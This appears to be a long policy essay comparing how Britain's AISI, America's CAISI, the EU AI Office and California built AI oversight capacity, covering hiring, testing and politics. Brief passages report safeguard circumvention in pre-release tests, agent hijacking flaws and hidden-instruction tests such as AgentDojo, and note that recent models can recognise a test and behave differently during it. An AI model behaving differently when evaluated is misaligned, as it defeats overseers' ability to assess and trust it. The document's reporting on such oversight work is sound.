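### How Britain built AISI

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the small team that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, reporting directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Hogarth later wrote that the department then had only one full-time frontier AI researcher.

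By the end of October the taskforce had recruited Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor of machine learning, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Its advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, as well as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Sunak turned the taskforce into AISI in November.

Ordinary civil service pay would have put off most of the people AISI wanted, so the government added a technical allowance. AISI's job advertisements have offered researchers and engineers total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the allowance makes up more than half of the pay at the top of that range. Leading AI companies pay several times as much, but the allowance made the jobs feasible for people who wanted to do the work anyway. AISI had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and over 100 the following year.

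Access to unreleased models took longer than hiring. At Bletchley, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but they signed nothing binding. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given governments this access. In November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic began selling an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of their first joint pre-release test, which they had run on that model. Both institutes found that people could routinely get around its built-in safeguards.

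AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, the testing software it made free for anyone to use and modify in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks, such as finding a password hidden on a practice network. A solver runs the model on each task and can give it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, inside a sealed-off environment. A scorer checks the result, either with a fixed rule or by having another model grade it. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on a new model by changing one setting.

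When AISI was renamed in February 2025, its stated purpose changed more than its tests did. It had tested from the start whether AI models could help with cyber-attacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and the head of GCHQ had been advising its staff since before it was called an institute. The government added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, to study problems such as fraud and child abuse images. But AISI also kept some of its work on AI's effects on society. Its researchers helped to run a study of almost 77,000 people, published after the renaming, on how well chatbots change political views.

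### A smaller start in Washington

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on 1 November 2023. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST and appointed its leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director in February 2024. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on managing AI risks, became chief technology officer, and Christiano joined as head of AI safety in April. The institute also set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups.

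The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Its early output, as listed by NIST, includes the joint test with Britain and two public drafts of guidelines for developers on managing the risk of misuse.

The two institutes had similar jobs but unequal resources. Britain had secured the funding and agreed the pay exceptions before it set up its institute, whereas the American institute had to start hiring without its own appropriation. It still has only about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News.

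President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI in January 2025, and Kelly left the next month. The Commerce Department kept the institute, renamed it CAISI and had it continue testing models. Three more developers agreed to testing in May 2026, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The centre's staff would also study versions of the models with some or all of their safeguards removed, to find out what the models can do without them.

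Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their own agreements, so five leading companies were taking part. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Its access, at least, was better under Trump than under Biden.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director, and replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the department's account that it decided on somebody else while Burns was completing the paperwork for new staff. The Washington Post reported that officials had forced Burns out because of his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. 张, in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*,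 an article on a Chinese financial news site, repeats the Post's account.

If the Post is right, the government lost a technically qualified director because it was on bad terms with the director's former employer. That is awkward for people who want regulators to recruit from the laboratories, and it differs from critics' usual worry that such recruits will be too friendly to their old employer.

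His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at Mitre, the non-profit consultancy that once reviewed drug applications for the FDA, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while remaining NIST's director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

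The department gave no reason for Fall's departure. It said it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, but the post was still empty in November.

### The halt in published evaluations

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal, who linked the instruction to growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

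There can be good reasons to keep such results secret, since a report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network could help others do the same. But the centre could have left out the dangerous details and published the rest. The most obvious excuse for the pause was that the White House had not finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It finished the framework in August, but the centre had not resumed publication by November.

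The framework is also secret. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September.

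Members of both parties objected. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) raised the halt with two White House officials in *CAISI Letter*. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the removal of both directors, the blocked reports, and the disappearance of documents about the centre's agreements with companies. Khanna also cited a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in which the American and British institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber-attacks. The two institutes' technical staff were evidently still able to work together.

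That June the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. It lifted the order at the end of the month, once Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan. The centre played no central part, according to 张. The department had both the legal power to remove a model from sale and a team that tests models, but it apparently used that power without relying much on the team.

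Adding legal powers may therefore do less than people hope. The British business committee wants the government to be able to halt a deployment, which AISI can't do. The American case suggests that the law should also specify whose evidence the minister must consider first.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

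This was less sudden than it looked. According to Reuters' summary, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal. Budd addressed his June letter to the same two officials.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings that would embarrass the AI industry. An informal arrangement makes this easier, because a phone call may not leave the kind of record that Congress could request if the order were written. The centre's staff also have little protection, since they have no permanent director to shield them from the White House and two directors have left since April.

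Others think the move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. The Mythos order partly supports this argument. If testers are absent when the government decides whether to take a model off the market, it is reasonable to move them closer to the people who decide.

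Britain made a similar change in July, when it moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, but AISI still publishes. Closeness to political leaders therefore can't be the whole problem. If CAISSI starts publishing again, and some of its reports are unwelcome to developers, the more charitable interpretation will look right. For now, the halt in publication supports the critics' view, though the staff's new reporting arrangement can't have caused the halt, which began earlier.

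The September name change, by contrast, seems to have made little difference. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's retitled general page on AI, still describes the agency's work as research, testing, guidelines and standards.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI lost a senior figure in the same period, but in very different circumstances. In September, Leung gave up her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in building the institute's research team.

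By then, people were asking whether a body without regulatory powers was still enough. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder.

AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, on 29 November (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). One of them, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI when the institute began. The directors focused on companies' use of AI to build their next models, which they thought was already speeding up development. They were much less sure how far it would go, and in particular whether AI could one day build better AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

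The directors said they "remain highly uncertain" even about their main warning, that AI could outrun people's ability to control it. Burnham read these passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) reproduces them in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors were firmer about existing safety techniques, writing in a passage quoted by The Straits Times that these have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be good enough for much more capable systems.

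Burnham responded within a day by publishing the letter, announcing a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and offering AISI's expertise to other countries. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he also gave AISI the new task of publishing details of proposed international standards before the G-20 meets in Miami. He told the committee that Sunak, a political opponent, deserved credit for founding the institute.

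Few regulators have this influence, but it depends on a prime minister who wants to hear the message. One who didn't could ignore the next letter. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a useful test of accountability with three conditions: somebody can see what the governed party is doing, can make it explain itself, and can impose consequences. AISI partly meets the first, as far as companies allow, and Parliament can ask for explanations, but Britain still lacks the third.

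AISI also lacks some of the access it would need to assess the subject of the letter. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter was written, explains that AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments inside AI companies, while people still set the priorities. Testers can't measure how much this speeds up research by giving a finished model a set of tasks. They need information from inside the company, such as how much of the research AI does and how much faster new models arrive as a result.

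Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, raised a related problem with Burnham, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories were themselves asking for intervention, and suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Whether companies would have to let these experts in is still undecided.

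### Which rules used the institutes' work?

Neither institute contributed to the best-known technical thresholds in AI law. Biden signed the order containing the American computing threshold on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris announced the American institute. EU negotiators agreed on theirs that December, a month after the British institute opened. The idea of linking dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards also came from outside the institutes, since Anthropic had published its first policy of this kind in September 2023.

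In May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments that the British and South Korean governments had arranged at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish similar policies and to take account of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments. AISI may well have helped with the text, but the commitments let each company set its own thresholds.

AISI is linked to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models through two vice-chairs of the groups that drafted it. Alexander Zacherl had worked at AISI in its early days, and Nitarshan Rajkumar had helped to found it as an adviser to the British science secretary. The code calls for developers to run the kinds of test that AISI runs. But many researchers shared the ideas behind these tests by 2024, and no public drafting record shows that a particular passage came from AISI.

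SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, would have required developers to consider the American institute's guidance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. There is no sign that the institute's draft guidelines on misuse have since become part of any binding rule. Reuters reports that the centre also has a role in the White House's testing framework, but outsiders cannot tell which of the centre's tests the framework uses while the document stays secret.

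The evidence that the institutes have affected products is much stronger. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI found ways around the same product's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI worked to close those too. Anthropic has said it redesigned part of its safeguards after similar tests by both institutes. The companies could have ignored these results, but they had a strong commercial reason to act, since a flaw that lets strangers hijack a customer's computer is bad for business. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that meant delaying a release.

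The clearest case of adoption is in testing. In January 2025 the American institute published its own version of AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, rebuilt to run on Inspect. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has also been moving its testing to Inspect. This is how Pierson's coordination effect begins. If a law one day requires standard evaluations, many will already be available to run on Inspect, which AISI's early staff designed.

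### Institutes in five other countries

Several other governments set up institutes, most of them much smaller. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside a public information technology agency. It had about 30 people in 2025 and mainly writes guidance on evaluation and coordinates the work of ministries. South Korea's opened in November 2024 in a state electronics research institute, with plans for a similar number of staff, and combines testing with policy research. Singapore gave the job to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, which studies testing methods and ways to check AI-generated content. Canada has a small government office that pays for research through its National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation. India divides projects on subjects such as bias and deepfake detection among universities and has no large central laboratory. Because universities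 do so much of the work in Singapore, Canada and India, comparing staff numbers there with AISI's would not be very informative.

### Why the two institutes diverged

Part of the gap between AISI and CAISSI fits the founding-staff view. AISI began with far more money and a way to pay specialists, and it is still much larger. Some of the people who shaped it in 2023 were still in charge when the directors wrote to Burnham. CAISSI started without its own appropriation and has, unsurprisingly, stayed small.

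In May 2026 the American centre, CAISI, had agreements with five leading companies and had completed more than 40 assessments. Over the next six months it lost its director and its right to publish, and its staff got new supervisors. Its poor start doesn't explain these changes. Politicians made most of them, and a staff three times the size could not have prevented them. Britain's AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, but successive prime ministers have wanted it, through a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of leader in 2026.

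That counts against a simple version of imprinting, in which similar founding conditions produce similar agencies. It fits the political view better, and it fits Lewis's finding that agencies created by the executive branch alone tend not to last as long as those created by statute.

The institutes' approach to testing has lasted much better than their leadership. Both still do what they set out to do in 2023, which is to get early access to a model by agreement, test it for dangerous capabilities and try to break its safeguards. In America this work continued through two changes of name, a change to a hostile government and the departure of the first director and both of her appointed successors, so other people were evidently able to carry on the founders' method.

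Imprinting is only one explanation. Any government would want to know whether a new model can attack its power grid. Companies have also had no strong reason to campaign against voluntary testing, because it places few demands on them. Under Marquis and Tilcsik's definition, imprinting requires a feature to persist after the conditions that suited it have changed, and until recently those conditions had barely changed.

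The institutes' circumstances may be changing now. If the greatest danger comes from research inside AI companies, testing a finished model shortly before its release will catch some problems too late. Rost also points out that recent models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. AISI would then need people who can analyse companies' internal research data, and an agreement or a law that lets them see it. An institute that moved its staff and money to this work over the next few years would be adapting to its circumstances. If it mostly kept testing finished models because that is what its staff know how to do, it would be a much better example of imprinting than anything either institute has done so far.

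## The European Union and California: laws written before the regulator had staff

The European Union and California set legal duties for AI developers without a technical regulator in place, whereas Britain and the United States hired testers but never gave them legal powers. EU negotiators agreed on the duties for general-purpose AI models in December 2023, about six months before the AI Office opened. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, imposed duties on the largest AI developers but did not create a technical regulator.

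These cases fit the founding-staff view poorly, because the laws were written before the regulators had staff. But staff could still have shaped the guidance on how companies should comply, and they may decide whether anyone checks that companies do.

### Counting the AI Office's staff

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to have 140 staff. That December the German MEP Axel Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called the office "massively understaffed". Voss, who had worked on the AI Act in Parliament, wrote that the Commission had promised 80 extra people for the Act a year earlier. The Commission seemed to have spread them across the whole office, whose other jobs include international coordination and "AI for societal good".

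Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a count for autumn 2025, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, passes on a New York Times figure from September 2026. With the numbers from the summer of 2026, they make this series:

| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the AI Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 planned | | The Commission's plan |
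| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| July 2026 | | 71 in the safety and compliance units | Politis |
| September 2026 | | about 40 in the safety unit | Uuk |

Most of these figures are consistent once it is clear what each one counts. The exception is the safety unit, which had "over 40" people in June and apparently 36 in July. A few people may have left, or one count may include vacancies or temporary staff. A difference in counting seems more likely, since the New York Times found about 40 again in September.

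If the safety unit has 36 to 40 people, then the compliance unit has 31 to 35, and together they make up about half of the office. Most of the rest work in units for robotics, innovation policy and the social benefits of AI.

The Commission reached its target of 140 staff two years after setting it, just before enforcement began. Critics therefore complain partly that the target was too low and covered too many other jobs. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025, but those units had about a third of that number in July 2026.

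Two other staffing figures can mislead. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the "approximately 40" contract posts that Politis expects during 2027. If so, the 38 were not yet at work when enforcement began. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan for 53 more people, but the office was also to take over enforcement from national authorities in some areas and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

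### Why hiring took so long

The AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. That is good pay by academic standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. AISI partly solved this problem with its technical allowance. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer one.

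Commission staff also have to be EU citizens, whereas AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. There is also pressure to balance recruits among the 27 member states, although Baneth thinks this is an unspoken political wish, not a formal rule. The pool of qualified Europeans was already small. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said many move to the United States for the money, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

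Applications take months to process, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

These rules don't explain everything, because the Commission applied much the same ones when it hired people to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Voss pointed out that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of both, had promised 200 staff for that team by the end of 2025. Platform regulation needs fewer machine learning specialists, which makes hiring easier. Still, Virkkunen made a choice about priorities when she set a target of 200 for one law and left the other with 71 people, which fits the political view. The office also began with €46.5 million, less than half of AISI's £100 million.

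Senior posts took the longest to fill. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported in June that the Commission had filled every senior post except head of the safety unit and chief scientific adviser. These were the posts that most required a scientist. The Commission had appointed Lucilla Sioli, already its director for AI, to lead the office.

After a hundred days the posts were still empty. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, urged the Commission to look outside its own staff for the scientific adviser, arguing that other scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a respected scientist in charge. The advertisement said the adviser would lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, including how it tested them. Applications closed in December 2024,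 but Euronews (2025) found in May that nobody had started.

The AI Office's safety unit got its head, Matthieu Delescluse, after eighteen months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, describes him as having two decades of experience in digital policy. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the scientific adviser's appointment as enforcement was starting, more than two years after the office opened.

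Some scientists joined despite the vacancies. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. Two hiring rounds in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. If early staff do shape the safety unit, it will probably be people like Brauner, who joined before their boss did.

### Outside experts write the Code of Practice

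The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives few details about how. The Code of Practice was supposed to supply the details by 2 May 2025. When drafting began in late 2024, only about 30 people in the AI Office were working on the Act, and Voss says only a small team was working on the code.

The Commission therefore asked outsiders to write it, appointing thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, across four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered identifying and assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and governing them inside the company. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, chaired the one on company governance, with Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, as a vice-chair.

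The chairs wrote each draft, and nearly a thousand participants commented on it in writing and in meetings. The first draft came out in November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment on it. The second came out five weeks after the first, and the third in March 2025. The chairs missed the May deadline and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before developers' legal duties began.

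Thirty officials working alone would have struggled to produce a comparable text. The final chapter on safety describes how to set a risk threshold in advance, how hard a tester should try to elicit a model's abilities, and how a developer should protect its model from theft. A few companies and research groups had developed much of this in the previous two years, and the chairs knew their work well. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

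The outside experts made up for the AI Office's thin staff during drafting, but they did much less for its ability to use the document afterwards. An official who reads a company's risk report in 2027 has to decide whether a test was demanding enough, and the text often leaves this to judgement. The chairs could have explained what they had in mind, but they were not employees and most went back to their other jobs.

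### Two provisions from first draft to final text

The list of risks changed a good deal between November 2024 and July 2025. The first draft named six systemic risks: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft kept four as compulsory and made others, including discrimination, optional. The final text kept the same four, but it also includes an instruction for developers to consider possible risks to public health, fundamental rights and society when they look for others.

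Discrimination was therefore partly restored. A developer need not test for it, but has to consider whether it might be a systemic risk. Automated AI research went from being a separate risk to being one of the capabilities a developer should take into account. That looks unfortunate after the warning AISI's directors gave Andy Burnham in November 2026, which was mainly about AI speeding up AI research.

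The outside chairs made these changes under pressure from companies that wanted a shorter list and civil society groups that wanted a longer one, so thin staffing at the AI Office is a poor explanation for them. The Act's definition of systemic risk also made it easier to defend the four risks that stayed on the list.

The code's third draft told developers to get an independent assessment before releasing one of the most advanced models, unless the model was safe enough not to need one. The final code kept this duty, with an exemption for models at least as safe as ones already assessed. It also covers developers who look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty in their own assessment.

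This second exemption is the clearest sign in the code of a shortage of technical capacity, since there is no point in requiring a test that nobody is available to run. But the shortage was across the whole field, so more staff at the AI Office would have helped only if the office had offered to do the testing itself. Technology trade associations had also opposed compulsory outside assessment, which is another reason for a lenient exemption.

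A better-staffed office might have asked for the right to run its own tests on every new model before release, but the Act had already made developers responsible for evaluating their models and limited when the office could step in. The chairs couldn't have changed that, however many officials were helping them. The code instead asks developers to send a report on each model, normally by the time they release it.

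### The first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only ask companies for access to their models. The Decoder reports that when the Commission was negotiating access to new models earlier that year, talks with OpenAI were under way but Anthropic was proving more difficult. The Commission hadn't decided who would use any access it got, though its spokesman named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's digital department as possibilities.

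The powers that began on 2 August allow the regulator to inspect a model without consent, but it still needs people who are ready to carry out the inspection.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, thought the office had "done its homework". This is a mildly encouraging sign of the staff's competence, although lawyers who advise on compliance benefit when companies take a regulator seriously.

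Writing to all the companies at once was close to what Christoph had recommended in May, and it suits a small office because letters take little work to send, though handling the answers takes more. The two units have 71 people, about two for each company the office wrote to, and those people also have other work. The Commission can save effort by placing more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice and sending most of its questions to those that didn't. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company that didn't sign.

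The office also asks outsiders to report problems. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes three new channels: one for complaints from the public and businesses, one for whistleblowers at AI companies, and one for firms that build products on somebody else's model. Political scientists call this fire-alarm oversight, because the regulator waits for an alarm instead of spending money on patrols. It works well for a misleading label or missing documentation, but badly for a dangerous ability that the developer's own staff haven't noticed, because nobody knows to report it.

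The July break-in at Hugging Face tested the new regime before it had properly begun. According to Euronext, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had its own incidents to disclose, had both told them privately before going public. It was less clear what the office could do about the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises. More engineers wouldn't have settled that question, which is about what the law covers.

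In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about signs that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, but the Commission still relies on the companies to describe their own failures.

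Voss was among the first to complain, even though he belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In a podcast that autumn, the MEP said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology. In November, two other MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined three non-profits and a group of researchers in an open letter to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs people who can check what developers declare, such as the computing power they used and their test results.

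The best-known demand is for 160 staff by 2030. An earlier open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for this number, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short article on a Czech site for AI entrepreneurs. The think tank Pour Demain had already recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models, as Christoph reported in May. How ambitious the target is depends on which staff it covers. The posts planned for 2027 would bring the safety and compliance units to about 111 people combined, more than two-thirds of the target, but if it covers only the safety unit, that unit would have to quadruple in size.

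AI Founders predicts that a team of 36 will act mainly on complaints, and that even half of the 160 would make systematic enforcement realistic. This is a guess, but it can be tested over the next few years.

It is too early to blame thin staffing for the AI Office's lack of drastic action. The Commission's platform team was bigger and had years of experience with competition cases. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Four months of letters from the AI Office would look normal by comparison. If the AI Office has opened no evaluation by the end of 2027, it will compare much less favorably with the platform team.

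### California drops its regulator

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the state's technology department. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year.

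Legislators removed the division from the bill that August. Anthropic had proposed this change, along with limits on the state's power to act before harm occurred. The bill kept a smaller board, which would have set standards for auditors and updated the definition of a covered model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress still opposed the amended bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He did not base the veto on a shortage of state experts.

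Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose work on the independence of American health agencies was discussed earlier. Their final report, in June 2025, recorded doubts about the state's capacity to regulate. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of serious incidents, and that third parties evaluate models. It also warned that early design choices shape later policy, a mild version of the path-dependence argument.

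SB 53 followed much of this advice. Large developers (those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, but state officials do not test the models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

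A less noticed provision of California's law requires companies to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. That office's main experience is with wildfires and earthquakes. AISI has staff who could interpret this kind of information, but it has to ask companies for it, whereas California is legally entitled to it.

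### Did doubts about capacity shape SB 53?

Limited capacity may explain the law's design. The governor's experts doubted how much California could handle, and the law that followed required little of the state. Publishing a document lets researchers and journalists do some of the checking for free. Incident reports also suit a government that doesn't yet know which failures are common. Wiener said the new bill drew on the experts' report, so its drafters had at least been exposed to those doubts.

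Under both SB 1047 and SB 53, developers would run the tests, so California did not give up state testing between the two bills. SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and audits. All three put burdens on companies, and the duty of care would also have meant work for the courts after something went wrong. None of them required the state to own a laboratory.

The audit requirement is the best test of the two explanations. Audits should suit a state with few experts, since somebody else does the technical work and the company pays. The expert report supported third-party evaluation. A version of SB 53 from July 2025 would have required yearly audits from 2030, which left more than four years for the state to set standards and for auditors to gain experience. Legislators still removed the requirement before passing the bill. The wish to avoid a second veto explains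 that much better than doubts about capacity do.

Some doubts about capacity may have remained even there, because somebody has to decide who is fit to audit a frontier developer, and a state without experts could approve bad auditors. But legislators dropped the audit duty completely, when they could have delayed it further or left the standards to a federal body.

Industry opposition also helps to explain California's lack of technical capacity. The state could have hired specialists through the Frontier Model Division, but the division was dropped after a developer proposed removing it. As in the earlier diagram of political will, staffing and rules, one political cause may explain both the lack of state testers and a law based on disclosure.

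Some companies fought SB 53, but Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. Many of the bill's duties matched what the leading developers already did voluntarily. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with California's rules. European officials had commissioned the code because they were short of staff, but this kind of use could keep it relevant after the shortage ends.

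### The effect on rules and on enforcement

In both places, the regulator's staffing had little effect on the main content of the law. The EU's legislators chose to rely on developers' own evaluations before the AI Office existed, and California's legislators dropped the heavier duties under pressure from companies and the threat of another veto. Legislators rejected several ideas, such as yearly audits, that they already had in writing, though they may themselves have known too little about testing to ask for anything more demanding.

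A shortage of staff probably explains why outsiders wrote so much of the EU's Code of Practice, and a shortage of evaluators probably explains one of its exemptions. Lobbying and the wording of the Act better explain other changes to the Code.

The case is stronger for enforcement in the EU, where the office must rely on what companies tell it until it has enough people to check. But politics is a serious rival explanation. According to the New York Times account, shortages of staff and money have hampered enforcement, but so have fears about Europe's competitiveness, and the commissioners hadn't decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. An office that expects little support from the commissioners may send letters because doing so carries little risk.

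The posts planned for 2027 should help separate these explanations. If the office fills them with testers and starts to evaluate models while the law and the commissioners stay the same, a lack of staff was probably what held it back. The code is also due for review at least every two years, so its first revision should come at about the same time. By then the office will have read a year of developers' reports, and its staff will be able to say which clauses have proved useless. If they mainly ask for better reports, habits formed when the office had few staff may have begun to shape the code after all.

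## Can governments buy the expertise they lack?

The European Commission took more than two years to find a lead scientific adviser for its AI Office. A private testing company can hire a good researcher within weeks and pay whatever it can afford. But buying technical capacity from such companies may not fully make up for a regulator's small starting staff. Somebody in government still has to choose the outside evaluator and judge its work, and a regulator that lacks experts may do both badly.

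### The case for private oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes handing most AI oversight to private bodies. Ball expects regulators to need AI themselves for tasks such as writing new tests and monitoring developers automatically, but government agencies tend to adopt new technology late. Congress also underfunds work that both parties support. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips, for example, has outdated computer systems and too little money. A private body could raise money from philanthropists, and developers might trust it with more information than they would give a regulator.

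Ball doesn't list recruitment among the problems unique to government, because the British and American institutes had by most accounts hired well.

The scheme would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses several private regulators.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them.
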